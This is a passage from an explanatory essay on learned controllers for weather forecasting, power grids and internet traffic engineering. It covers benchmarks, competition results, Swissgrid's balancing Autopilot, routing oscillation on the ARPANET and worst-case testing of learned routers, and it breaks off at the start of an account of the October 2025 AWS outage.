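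The National Weather Service said in its interview about the 2025 season that the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any single model. Lowry contradicts this for tracks, writing that DeepMind's model also beat the official forecast at most time horizons in 2025. The forecasters have a better case on consistency. Models can jump back and forth every six or twelve hours, whereas the center deliberately gives up some accuracy to change its forecast gradually. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast may prefer a slightly worse forecast that doesn't reverse itself within hours. Even here, the usual measure of success, average error in nautical miles, covers only part of what people want because it leaves out consistency.

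Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana in October 2026. DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

People still issue the warnings. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), an AFP news agency report, the center's operations chief, Dan Brown, says that specialists decide which models best capture a given storm and blend them. They also examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. The AI model is thus a forecast-only system. Google DeepMind publishes the model's latest forecasts on a public website, Weather Lab, but the center's specialists decide how much these forecasts influence the official forecasts and warnings.

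Brown adds that physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. Weather forecasting has therefore used inexact simulators, corrected by observations, to help create its records. Grid engineers could do something similar, but their records contain few blackouts, and a shortage of extreme cases is already a problem for weather. Nearly 5,000 storms is far fewer than 44 million chess games. AI weather models have persistently underestimated how strong storms become, according to Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

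### Lee's argument that chess misleads

Lee wrote his essay in late 2023 to argue against the idea that one superintelligent system could take over the world, but much of it also applies to superhuman specialists. He argues that chess has simple rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power can always improve a program's play, but in most important work, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. A student who reached the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks wouldn't gain a superhuman understanding from reading 180 more. Lee suspected that AI would likewise level off around human performance on many tasks, because going further takes slow trial and error in the real world. He gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb.

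The prediction of a plateau has not held up well. DeepMind's hurricane model learned largely from records that forecasters also had, and it now predicts tracks better than they do. Lee's comparison with textbooks fails here because raw records, unlike textbooks, can contain patterns that no expert has found. In mathematics, where a computer can easily check a formal proof, AI systems have since proved results that no person had proved.

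Hidden information doesn't always stop AI either. One reader commented under Understanding AI's essay that AlphaStar, an AI system for the video game StarCraft, plays better than almost all people even though the game hides much of what the opponent is doing. The reader also observed that the rules of chess don't include the rook's value of five points. People learned that value from experience, so even Lee's student program depended on knowledge.

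Lee also argues that knowledge doesn't transfer easily between fields, so knowing a lot about French literature won't help a system design rockets. He expects the best AI for that job to come from companies that already know about rockets, or from partnerships with them. The hurricane work partly supports him, since DeepMind developed its model with the National Hurricane Center and other weather agencies. But eNCA reports that the company uses the same model for everyday weather, and it has done better than models built specifically for hurricanes, so knowledge evidently transfers well between closely related tasks. For a grid, this suggests that an outside developer could bring a good general weather or demand model, but would still need the operator's records of its equipment and faults.

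Lee's point about trial and error remains strong for infrastructure. In games, mathematics and weather forecasting, a developer can check a system's answers often and with little effort. A utility can't do this for a new way of preventing blackouts, because it may wait years for conditions that would test it. Its simulator can generate any number of blackouts, but only the kinds its model allows. More computing power lets a controller practise on those for longer, but finding out what the model leaves out requires measurements from the real grid.

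## Electricity grids

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. The operators in its control room have to keep four conditions true at all times:

- Supply equals demand. If generation falls short, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe.
- Every line stays under its thermal limit. Current heats a line, and a hot line sags towards the ground. As van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain, disconnecting an overloaded line is often better than letting it ruin equipment.
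- Voltage stays within a safe range, often within 5% of its intended value.
- The grid can survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service.

The N-1 rule is the hardest to check because it concerns failures that haven't happened. Instruments can show that every line is within its limit now, but only a calculation can show whether that would still be true after a fault.

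Fixed rules already automate much of the work of running a grid. Power stations raise their output within seconds when the frequency falls, and regulators on the generators hold the voltage steady. A central signal adjusts the fastest reserves every few seconds. Relays disconnect faulty equipment, and if the frequency falls far enough, other relays cut off whole districts to save the rest of the grid. People still decide which slower reserves to buy, which power stations to pay to change their plans, and how to connect the lines at each substation. Researchers mostly want learned controllers for these slower decisions.

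### Rerouting power on a three-node grid

Power spreads over all the available routes, and more of it takes the easier ones, so an operator can't send power from a particular generator to a particular customer.

Suppose a power station at A supplies a town at B that uses 90 MW. One line runs directly from A to B, and two more lines make a second route through C. All three lines are electrically equal, so the route through C is twice as hard to get through and carries half as much:

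direct line = 90 × 2/3 = 60 MW

route through C = 90 × 1/3 = 30 MW

Line A–C is overloaded because it can carry only 20 MW, while the other two lines can carry 100 MW each. One remedy is redispatch, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others less. Suppose B has a small power station whose electricity costs €50 per MWh more than A's. Another remedy is to switch off ("open") A–C so that all the power takes the direct line.

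| Choice | Direct line | Line A–C | Extra fuel cost per hour | If the direct line then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 MW | 30 MW (overloaded) | €0 | 90 MW moves to A–C, which soon disconnects too |
| Open A–C | 90 MW | 0 MW | €0 | B loses all its power at once |
| Produce 30 MW at B | 40 MW | 20 MW | €1,500 | 60 MW moves to A–C, which soon disconnects too |
| Produce 70 MW at B | 13 MW | 7 MW | €3,500 | 20 MW moves to A–C, exactly its limit |

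Opening A–C clears the overload at no cost but leaves the town dependent on a single line. Only the last choice can withstand the loss of any one line. Minimising the sum of fuel costs and present overloads will still lead to opening A–C, because it scores zero on both. For the last choice to score best, the objective would have to include the flows after each possible failure.

Opening a line can be safe. Real grids usually have many routes between two places, so opening one line to relieve another may still leave plenty of routes. But a controller whose objective covers only the present can't distinguish these cases from those where the switch leaves the grid fragile.

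### Why the search is hard

Operators can also change the routes power takes through the grid by splitting a substation. Many substations have two busbars, thick conductors that connect lines, generators and local demand. The substation acts as a single node if everything is on one busbar or the two are joined, and as two nodes if operators divide the elements between separate busbars. Engineers call the pattern of connections the topology.

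Each of the k elements at a substation with two busbars can connect to either one, which gives 2^k arrangements. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing electrically, so only about 2^(k−1) arrangements are distinct. That is 64 for a substation with 7 elements and 65,536 for one with 17. Two substations with 17 elements each have about 4.3 billion combinations. A computer checking one combination every millisecond would take about 50 days, and far longer if it also checked each possible failure, but operators may have only minutes to respond to an overload.

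Operators cope by considering very few options. *RL2Grid* (2025), which introduces a set of test problems for learned controllers, describes how operators change the topology by hand, guided by what has worked before. According to *Network Topology Optimisation*, a report by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), NESO normally carries out one pre-identified switching action, and in rare cases two. The report estimates that considering two or three actions together could reduce the cost of balancing Britain's grid by 1–3%. That cost was £2.5 billion in 2023/24, so a 3% saving would be about £75 million a year.

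### How a learned controller practises

A learned controller finds out through practice which few layouts are worth trying, so it doesn't need to examine billions of them. Most researchers train it in Grid2Op, the French grid operator RTE's open-source simulator, which advances in five-minute steps.

The inputs include each generator's output, the demand at each point, whether each line is connected, and each line's loading, which is its flow divided by its limit. (Line A–C in the example has a loading of 30/20, or 1.5.) In *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a simulated grid with 14 substations has 473 such numbers, and one with 118 substations has 4,460.

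The controller can split or rejoin a substation, switch a line, change the output of generators, or charge and discharge batteries. By default, Grid2Op allows changes at only one substation and one line per step, and whatever the controller has just switched needs time before it can switch it again. Training then works like this:

1. The simulator loads a stretch of artificial but realistic demand and generation, lasting a week or a month.
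2. The controller receives the inputs and chooses an action, which may be to do nothing.
3. The simulator works out the new flows, applies planned maintenance and sometimes disconnects a line at random, as a storm might. It also disconnects lines that stay overloaded for more than three steps.
4. If part of the grid ends up cut off or short of power, the run ends, and the controller collects no more reward.
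5. Training adjusts the controller according to the rewards it collected.

For topology, Marchesini and colleagues use a reward with three parts:

reward = α × survival + β × overloads + η × cost

The overload and cost terms are penalties, and people choose the weights α, β and η. Training usually also discounts later rewards, multiplying each by γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and a day has 288 steps, a reward 24 hours away counts for about 6% of its value. Training may therefore do little to discourage an action that causes trouble the next day.

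None of the three parts directly measures whether the grid could survive the next failure. The controller can learn to avoid fragile layouts only from the random disconnections, which penalize such a layout only when the wrong line happens to fail. This is weaker than the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive any one failure, including those that never came up in training. Marchesini and colleagues list explicit N-1 security among the features their benchmark still lacks.

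### The L2RPN competitions

RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) in 2019. Van der Sar and colleagues describe how the organisers made the problem harder over time.

| Competition | Substations | What was new | What won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Run a grid for a month using only switching | Two learned controllers, one of which simulated its best ideas before choosing |
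| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance and about 65,000 possible actions | A learned controller whose neural network followed the layout of the grid |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | An opponent that disconnected lines, and more renewable power | A learned controller that proposed actions, then simulated them |
| 2021 | 36 | Raising an alarm when an operator should help | Learned proposals combined with fixed rules and emergency measures |
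| 2022 | 118 | A possible energy mix for 2050, with under 3% fossil fuel | A version of AlphaZero's method plus a program that adjusted generators |
| 2023 | 118 | The 2022 problem again | A learned controller plus a program that adjusted generators |

Machine learning contributed less to these results than the list of winners suggests. In 2022 the second-placed team simulated 314 promising actions and chose the best. It had tried reinforcement learning, but the results were no better. The third-placed team also used no learning. It picked 1,000 actions at random in advance, then simulated them at each step. Most of the winners also relied on simulating actions before taking them, and on a fixed rule that left the grid alone until a line was close to its limit.

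The 2022 winners, from the Austrian company enliteAI, measured what learning added to their system by comparing it with a version that could only adjust generators (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*). The full system had a survival rate of 82%, compared with 75% for the generator-only version, and reduced the cost of redispatch by 60%. The team expects smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators avoid switching that brings little benefit.

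Fuxjäger and colleagues then tested how well the system's plans held up when the wind forecast was wrong. The system planned a day's switching, and the simulator changed the wind output, for example by raising it 25% in the east and lowering it 25% in the west. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion. A few did much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. An operator who looked only at the average would miss these cases, so the researchers propose showing operators how each plan performs under several forecasts and letting them choose between more switching and more redispatch.

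The paper also mentions earlier controllers that surpassed human performance at arranging a grid's topology. This is a much narrower achievement than outperforming operators at running a grid, because in these competitions Grid2Op handles voltage and the balance between supply and demand, and the controller deals only with overloaded lines.

### What standard methods achieve in MARL2Grid-TR

Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work at RTE, presented a newer benchmark, MARL2Grid-TR, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It divides each simulated grid among several controllers because real grids also have separate control areas. The researchers measured survival as the share of a run during which the grid keeps working, and tested the trained controllers on two years of data.

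| Method | Switching, 14 substations (runs of four weeks) | Adjusting generators and batteries, 118 substations (runs of one week) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 29% |
| Reconnect lines by a fixed rule | not tested | 34% |
| One learned controller for the whole grid | 38% | 67% |
| Best team of learned controllers | 79% | 58% |

Learning clearly helped in both tasks, but even the best results are far from good enough for a real grid. A survival of 67% means the simulated grid lasted, on average, less than five days of a seven-day run. The team method that did best at the switching task on the small grid failed altogether on the grid with 118 substations.

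The researchers give several reasons for that failure. Good switching sequences are very rare among the many possible ones, so a controller seldom finds one by chance. An action that relieves lines in one area often overloads lines far away, which a controller with only local measurements can't predict. Penalties arrive late, so it is hard to learn which action caused them. Early mistakes can be impossible to undo, because switches need time before they can move again and overloaded lines disconnect.

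Marchesini and colleagues got worse results when they added safety limits, training versions that had to keep overloads, or losses of supply, below a set level. On the small grid, the best of these survived only 19% of the time, about the same as doing nothing. Other researchers have tried leaving the limits out of training and putting a safety shield around the grid controller instead.

These scores are consistent with the 82% from the competition, because the 2022 winner had narrowed its switching options to 2,000 in advance and could simulate an action before taking it. Marchesini and colleagues tested widely used learning methods without that help. The comparison suggests that having a good simulator available during operation helps a controller more than further training does. However, an error in the simulator can then cause mistakes both in training and in use.

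Training a model to copy expert operators wouldn't solve the problem either, because they can't find the best topology for a large grid themselves.

### Topology tools in control rooms

Grid operators use software to find useful switching actions, nearly always as decision support. NESO interviewed nine grid operators and six software suppliers, and found tools at least partly in use at 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. Most of the tools are used to plan for the same day or the next. A support team typically runs the software and advises the control room, which carries out any switching. Only a handful of operators use machine learning for this, and they are in the early stages.

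Even these modest tools can pay for themselves. According to NESO, one in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs. It does this by clearing overloaded lines, the problem in the three-node example.

NESO found no tool that handles thermal limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. Stability means generators stay in step in the seconds after a fault. Most tools use a simplified calculation that ignores voltage. It is usually within 1–2% of the full calculation, but its error can reach about 25%. The full calculation is 18 times slower on a network the size of Britain's, so developers typically search with the simple version and check the best candidates with the full one. This works as long as the simple version doesn't rule out the layouts that are best for voltage.

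NESO reports that one supplier's product executes 95% of switching actions automatically, choosing from robust options under rules that operators define. But it also reports that the tools aren't integrated with the control-room systems that monitor and operate equipment, so the 95% figure is poor evidence that software opens live breakers without approval. NESO plans a first version of its own system, for thermal limits, by March 2028, with voltage and stability to follow, and expects the complete system in 2036. It estimates that full automation would cost £50–100 million.

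### Voltage control on a model of New England

Most topology tools leave out voltage, which rose out of control in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Operators correct voltage by changing the settings of equipment such as generators and transformers. The right correction depends on the grid's layout, so a controller trained on one layout might fail on another.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested deep reinforcement learning for controlling grid voltage in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Several of them work at ISO New England, which runs the grid in six US states. Despite the paper's title, the controllers acted only in simulation, but the largest simulation used ISO New England's own model of its grid, which has about 21,000 connection points. The researchers merged points joined only by breakers, which left about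 1,200 points and 3,400 lines and other branches.

The controller received a positive reward when every voltage was within 5% of its intended value, a negative reward when some were outside that range, and a large penalty when the voltages were much worse or the simulation found no workable solution. It trained on 20 selected outages, each with one or two elements out of service. The researchers then tested it in 5,000 scenarios with 10 outages not included in its training, and it brought the voltages back into range in a single step every time.

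This result is much better than any for topology because voltage control in the study meant correcting one situation at a time, without planning a week ahead. The settings also vary smoothly, so a nearly right answer is usually nearly as good, whereas one wrong switch can cut off a town.

The researchers tested only 10 new outages, which they chose themselves, while a grid with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single outages and about 5.8 million possible pairs. They compared learned controllers with one another, not with ISO New England's operators or current methods. The results show that a controller can cope with some unfamiliar layouts, but not how often it would fail on the rest.

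Shi and colleagues also tested the effect of simulator errors on a smaller artificial grid with 200 connection points. They trained controllers on models in which the lines' impedance (how strongly they oppose the current) was wrong by up to 20%, then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still fixed the voltages almost as well as before. In the three-node example, an impedance 20% higher on the direct line would push 34 MW through C instead of the 30 MW the controller's model predicts. A controller that corrects voltages with some margin can tolerate an error of that size, but one that runs a line right up to its limit can't.

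Another experiment shows how much a controller's behavior depends on its objective. When the reward covered only voltage, the controller changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Each change wears the equipment, but the reward didn't account for wear. After the researchers added a bonus for each transformer left unchanged, the controller made fewer changes.

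Some of what operators want is much harder to put into numbers. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to teach a controller rules that operators express in words. During training, a language model scores the controller's behaviour against the rules, and human experts correct doubtful scores. The finished controller runs without the language model. It behaved more safely than one trained on the ordinary reward, but the researchers tested it only on standard grid models with 30 and 118 connection points. Using a general model to help build a specialist in this way also creates a new way for errors to enter the objective, since the language model's mistakes would become part of what the controller learns to pursue.

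### Balancing in a closed loop at Swissgrid

Swissgrid's software, the Optimizer Autopilot, has more authority than any of these tools, but it makes a simpler decision. It buys balancing power and doesn't switch lines. It chooses among three kinds of reserve, two that are slower and cheaper and one that is fast, automatic and expensive. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, operators use a slower kind first and keep the fast one for critical situations. A good forecast helps by giving the slower reserves time to respond.

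The software began in May 2024 as decision support, and the control room hardly used it. Operators were sceptical and didn't have time to read its advice and carry it out. Steiner says the company brought in interns to help operate it, which raised usage until the automatic version replaced it a year later.

In November 2025 Swissgrid reported that the Autopilot was making 96% of activations. Its imbalance forecasts were off by an average of 51 MW, compared with 81 MW for the expert operators who used to do the job, and the projected annual cost was €198 million instead of €256 million. However, the operators were working under time pressure, and the figures come from the company that built the software.

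Part of the saving comes from taking more risk. The Autopilot uses about a quarter more of the slow reserves than the operators did, and over a quarter less of the fast reserve. When it buys too much, it has to buy power in the opposite direction to compensate, and these counter-activations rose by about 10%. In its presentation, Swissgrid calls this approach "riskier, but economically optimal". The risk is tolerable because the fast reserve can cover an ordinary forecasting error. It would be much more serious if a large error came when that reserve was already in use.

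The actual savings are less certain than the projected ones. Swissinfo reports that the software saved €20 million in 2025, while Bult and Zumwald, Swissgrid's chairman and chief executive, put the savings at "tens of millions of francs" in *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, their introduction to the annual report. At the projected rate of €58 million a year, the software would have saved nearly €40 million from May to December, although the figures may not cover the same costs. Swissgrid (2026) also reports that activations of the fast reserve were 22% lower in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. However, the Autopilot was running for only about half of those months in 2025, and better solar forecasts by market participants also contributed to the fall.

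Utilities and traders in Switzerland belong to balance groups, which must match the electricity they buy and produce with what they sell and use. Until the end of 2025, a group paid a penalty for any mismatch, even one that helped the grid. Since January 2026, all groups have faced a single price for mismatches, and a group can earn money if its mismatch offsets the national one.

Before the change, Swissgrid's data scientists warned that it could cause the groups and the Autopilot to work against each other. If the Autopilot forecasts a shortage of 100 MW and buys 100 MW, while several groups notice the same shortage and add 60 MW of their own, the grid has a surplus of 60 MW and the Autopilot has to buy in the opposite direction. Swissgrid expected such reactions to cause a distribution shift, since records from before 2026 contain few of them.

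The data scientists expected a model retrained on recent data alone to do better in the few situations where groups react and worse in all the others, so they proposed running a long-term and a short-term model side by side, with a third model to combine their forecasts. They also proposed adding alarms, dashboards and joint training for the operators. In *Active Balancing Meeting*, a Swissgrid presentation from June, Loser (2026) describes the new price as a business opportunity for groups that help the grid, but one that demands more precision and flexibility. Swissgrid's reported savings are all from 2025, when the groups had much less reason to respond to the imbalances that the Autopilot was meant to correct.

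## Packet routing and internet traffic

Network engineers can choose the path that data takes, but grid operators lack this freedom because electricity spreads over every available line. Routers direct data in packets, which are small pieces of a message, usually no more than about 1,500 bytes, with the address of the receiving computer attached. A web page may need thousands of them.

Each router has a forwarding table that lists blocks of addresses and the outgoing link for each. When a packet arrives, the router finds the most specific block that contains the packet's destination address and sends the packet out on that block's link. The lookup is far too fast for anyone to supervise, but it is purely mechanical, and the decisions about which link to use are made when the table is filled.

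Inside a single network, engineers usually give every link a weight. The routers exchange these weights until they all have the same map, and each one calculates the path with the lowest total weight to every destination. Suppose the direct link from A to D has a weight of 10, while A–B has a weight of 3 and B–D has a weight of 4. Router A sends packets for D through B, because 7 is less than 10. If B–D fails, the routers update one another's maps and A switches to the direct link.

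The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately managed networks, and nobody has a map of all their links. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which chain of other networks. A neighbour with several routes to the same addresses chooses mainly by its operator's commercial preferences, and then usually takes the shortest chain.

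None of this involves learning or accounts for how busy the links are. The shortest path can be congested while a slightly longer one is nearly empty.

### Why routing on measured delay can oscillate

An obvious remedy is to raise a link's routing metric as its traffic increases. The ARPANET, the US research network that grew into the internet, did this. From 1979, each node measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported any significant change to all the other nodes, which then recalculated their routes. Khanna and Zinky (1989) explain in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* that this method was effective in light and moderate traffic but unstable in heavy traffic.

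They give the example of two regions joined by two identical links, A and B. Suppose each link can carry 100 packets a second, 120 packets a second need to cross, and nearly all of them are using A. The measured delay is long on A and short on B, so every node moves its traffic to B at almost the same moment. At the next measurement B is the slow link, and the nodes all move their traffic back. One link is always overloaded and the other nearly idle, although an even split of 60 packets a second on each would have overloaded neither.

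The measurements were accurate, but they described the delay before the routers changed routes in response. The wide range of possible values for the routing metric made that response worse. A busy link's metric could be 20 times that of a quiet link of the same speed, and in a network with two line speeds the ratio could reach 127.

In July 1987 engineers changed the link costs used to calculate routes, but not the calculation itself. They averaged each measurement with earlier ones and capped the cost of a busy link at about three times that of an idle one, so a busy link could push traffic onto a detour at most two links longer. Between one report and the next, a link's cost could change by little more than half the cost of an idle link. A new link started at its highest cost, so traffic moved onto it gradually.

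At peak hours, round-trip delay fell by 46% while traffic rose by 13%. Part of the improvement came from traffic having shorter distances to travel, but Khanna and Zinky credit most of it to the new routing metric. The drawback was that packets no longer always took the quickest path. Swissgrid's data scientists warned of a similar overreaction, in which balance groups and the Autopilot might all respond to the same shortage.

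### Traffic engineering as an optimisation

Large operators now manage congestion mostly by central calculation, which they call traffic engineering. *Near-optimal Online Traffic Engineering* (Ghavidel, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. Every five minutes or so, a controller collects traffic data, predicts the demand between each pair of sites, decides how to split it over a few prepared paths, and sends the new rules to the switches.

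A common objective is to keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible:

minimise the largest value of f(e) / c(e) over all links e

f(e) = Σ D(s,t) × r(p), summed over every path p that uses link e

Here c(e) is the capacity of link e and f(e) is the traffic on it. D(s,t) is the demand from site s to site t, and r(p) is the share of that demand that the controller sends along path p. The shares for each pair of sites must add up to 1.

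Suppose two sites need to exchange 12 gigabits a second. The direct path can carry 10 and a detour can carry 5. If x goes by the direct path, the two loads, as fractions of capacity, are x/10 and (12 − x)/5. Raising x increases the first and reduces the second, so the heavier load is minimized when the two are equal, at x = 8, with both paths 80% full. Shortest-path routing would put all 12 on the direct path and lose a sixth of the traffic.

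However, the controller has to choose the split before it knows the demand. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (Perry, Frujeri and colleagues, 2023) shows why a good forecast isn't always enough. In its example, sites A and B both send traffic to D, either directly or through C, and every link has a capacity of 1. In each interval, one of the two sites, chosen at random, sends 5/3 and the other sends 5/6.

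The average demand is 5/4 from each site, and the best split for that average sends two thirds of the traffic directly. But with that split, the busier site puts 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 on its direct link, which is 11% over capacity. If both sites send 60% directly, the busier one exactly fills its direct link and the shared link from C to D carries 0.4 × (5/3 + 5/6) = 1, so no link overflows whichever site is busier. A system trained to choose splits can find the 60% split without forecasting demand.

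### From Q-routing to learned traffic engineering

In 1993 Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, put a small reinforcement learner in every node of a simulated network. Each node keeps an estimate Q of how long a packet will take to reach a given destination through a given neighbour. After sending a packet, it corrects the estimate:

change in Q = η × (q + s + t − Q)

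Q is a node's estimate of how long a packet will take to reach its destination through a given neighbour. After sending a packet, the node adds the time the packet waited in its queue (q), the time it took to transmit (s) and the neighbour's own best estimate for the rest of the trip (t). It then moves Q towards this total by a fraction η of the difference. This fraction, the learning rate, was usually 0.5. Suppose Q is 20 milliseconds, the packet waited 9 and took 1 to send, and the neighbour reports 18. The total is 28, so Q rises by 0.5 × 8 to 24. If Q for another neighbour is 22, the node sends the next packet to that neighbour.

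On an irregular network of 36 nodes, Q-routing did about as well as shortest-path routing when traffic was light. In heavier traffic, shortest-path routing jammed two nodes in the centre, while Q-routing learned to send some packets on longer routes. When traffic eased, Q-routing was slow to shift back and never fully returned to the shortest paths, because a node updates its estimate of delivery time only for the neighbour it is using.

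Boyan and Littman tried to fix this by having each node request estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. The network then found the shortest paths in light traffic, but in heavy traffic the fresher information made the instability worse, and traffic swung back and forth between two bottlenecks, much as it had on the ARPANET. Sending packets in random directions to explore was no better, because the extra packets would cause congestion.

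Later systems for wide-area networks train on records instead of exploring on live traffic. This works better for routing than for grids or markets, because a computer can use a record of each site's traffic demand to calculate exactly how any split of traffic across paths would have loaded the links. The calculation assumes that demand would have been the same under different routing, which isn't quite true, since senders slow down when they meet congestion.

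Perry and colleagues' system, DOTE, takes in the last 12 snapshots of traffic demand and outputs how to split traffic among the available paths. The expected load on the busiest link is a bowl-shaped function of these splits, so they could train DOTE with gradient descent and didn't need reinforcement learning. An earlier method based on reinforcement learning did very badly in their tests, even on a small research network.

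*Teal* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning to route traffic on networks too large for a conventional solver to handle in time. A neural network can't guarantee that its answer stays within the capacity of every link, so Teal finishes with a few rounds of ordinary optimisation to reduce any overloads.

In *LMTE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a narrow controller around a general-purpose language model. They left the model unchanged and trained small neural networks to convert maps and traffic records into inputs it can process, and to turn its output into traffic splits. The controller did better than a version with the language model removed.

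| System | Network | Time per decision | Conventional solver's time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTE | Microsoft's, roughly 100 sites | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | Close to a planner that knows the demand in advance |
| Teal | 754 sites | 0.95 seconds | Nearly 10 minutes | Carried 90.6% of demand; the solver carried 87.2% |
| Teal | 1,739 sites | 0.97 seconds | Up to 5.5 hours | Carried 89.4% of demand; the solver was too slow to use |
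| LMTE | 158 and 197 sites | At least 10 times faster than the solver | Varies with the network | Busiest link 8–15% less loaded than with the best alternative |

Learned systems can outperform solvers without being better at optimisation. On the network of 754 sites, the solver lost because its answers arrived late and old routes stayed in use. With unlimited time, its routes would have carried more traffic than Teal's, which were 4.8% short of the optimum. LMTE beat a solver that relied on a moving average to forecast traffic, so LMTE's advantage may come mostly from anticipating traffic better. On small networks, a solver finishes in under a second, so there is little reason to replace it.

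Computers that send traffic also make control decisions, using congestion control to set how fast they transmit. Conventional methods slow down when packets go missing or delays grow, but researchers have also trained controllers to set the rate. *CCLab* (2026) tested several controllers by training an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth so that each controller wasted as much of it as possible. Two learned controllers, Orca and Canopy, lost about 12% and 7% of their utilisation respectively, less than the conventional ones lost. Learned controllers are evidently not always more fragile, at least against this kind of disturbance.

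### Broken links and unfamiliar traffic

When a path fails, the simplest response is to divide its traffic among the surviving paths in proportion to their existing shares. A split of 60%, 30% and 10% becomes 75% and 25% if the first path goes down. DOTE does this. On Microsoft's network it still outperformed a method that optimised for forecast demand, even when that method knew in advance which links would fail, because forecast errors reduced performance more than link failures did.

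Newer systems take the altered network map as an input. *Geminet* (2025) tested two such systems on a European research network, and both handled random link failures better than DOTE. Teal treats a broken link as one with no capacity. With up to 200 links down on the largest network tested, it carried 6% to 33% more of the demand than the alternatives, chiefly because it recalculated sooner. *ReWeave* (2025) builds on the finding that about 70% of unplanned failures involve a single link. It adds a detour around the broken link, so the learned system can keep its usual set of paths without retraining.

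Learned routing systems have more difficulty with traffic unlike their training data. On two research networks, DOTE stayed within a few percent of the optimum on average for four weeks without retraining. But *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) tested DOTE on the later demands that differed most from its training data, and it did worse than a method that ignores past traffic. When Yuan and colleagues trained LMTE on only the oldest quarter of the records, its performance dropped by 7–8% on two networks and by 15% on a third. Xu and colleagues concede that Teal achieves its results by "overfitting" to one network and its usual demand, and they suggest running a conventional method alongside it as a fallback.

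Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, trained a program called LENS to look for the patterns of demand that a system handles worst. LENS edits a pattern step by step, and its reward is the difference between the traffic an optimal solver would carry and the traffic the system under test carries. The researchers trained their own versions of LMTE and Teal on a map of Google's network, and both scored above 99.5% on ordinary test data.

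LENS found demands for which LMTE fell short of the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity, and Teal by 64.7%. Many of those demands would be unusual in practice, so the researchers repeated the search, keeping each demand and the total below the highest values in the training data. The gaps shrank to 15.4% and 9.4%, still large for systems that had looked almost perfect. Nobody knows how often real traffic comes close to these patterns, but average results over ordinary days can't rule them out.

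Hand-written shortcuts also perform badly in some cases, and LENS found one such case for a rule that sends small demands along the shortest path. Engineers can express a rule like that mathematically and calculate its worst case exactly, but doing so for a language model with billions of parameters is impractical.

The case for machine learning also depends on solvers staying slow. Ghavidel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LENS, divide the calculation among the switches. A coordinator assigns a penalty to each stretch of network that several demands share, the switches shift some traffic away from stretches with high penalties, and the process repeats. In an emulated network of about 750 sites, this method produced near-optimal traffic splits within seconds of a change, with no training. If it works as well in live networks, learned systems will lose much of their speed advantage,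 and the case for them will depend on how much better they predict traffic.

### What runs in live networks

The tests of DOTE, Teal and LMTE used recorded or artificial traffic, and none put the system in charge of a live network. Cloud companies and internet providers run traffic engineering in a closed loop, but according to Ghavidel and colleagues, most of these systems choose routes with an optimiser or a hand-written heuristic. If they use machine learning, it is more likely to be for forecasting demand, as at Swissgrid.

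Amazon's cloud division (AWS) and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, have described other closed loops in their outage reports.

| Function | Who runs it | What it does without approval | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic engineering | Cloud companies and internet providers | Changes how traffic is split between paths | Sometimes the forecast; seldom the choice of route |
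| Address records | AWS | Updates the records that lead customers to its servers | None described |
| Health checks | AWS | Takes apparently faulty equipment out of service | None described |
| Bot detection | Cloudflare | Scores every request; customers' rules can block on the score | The score |

Cloudflare's bot detector is the clearest case of a learned model acting on live traffic. It affects which requests reach a website, but it doesn't choose their route.

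Telecom operators often describe their automation in terms of "autonomous network levels". TM Forum, an industry association, defines a scale from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, full autonomy, based on whether people or systems perform tasks such as monitoring, analysis and decision-making. An operator that announces it has reached level 4 is therefore claiming that its staff have little to do, often for selected functions only, but this isn't evidence that a learned model makes the decisions.

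### The AWS outage of October 2025

Before a program can send packets to a service, it has to look up the numerical address for the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS). On the night of 19 October 2025, the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, became empty in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to two automatic programs that interfered with each other.

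A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the equipment that should receive traffic. AWS runs three copies of another program, the Enactor, which apply the plans independently so that updates continue if one copy fails.

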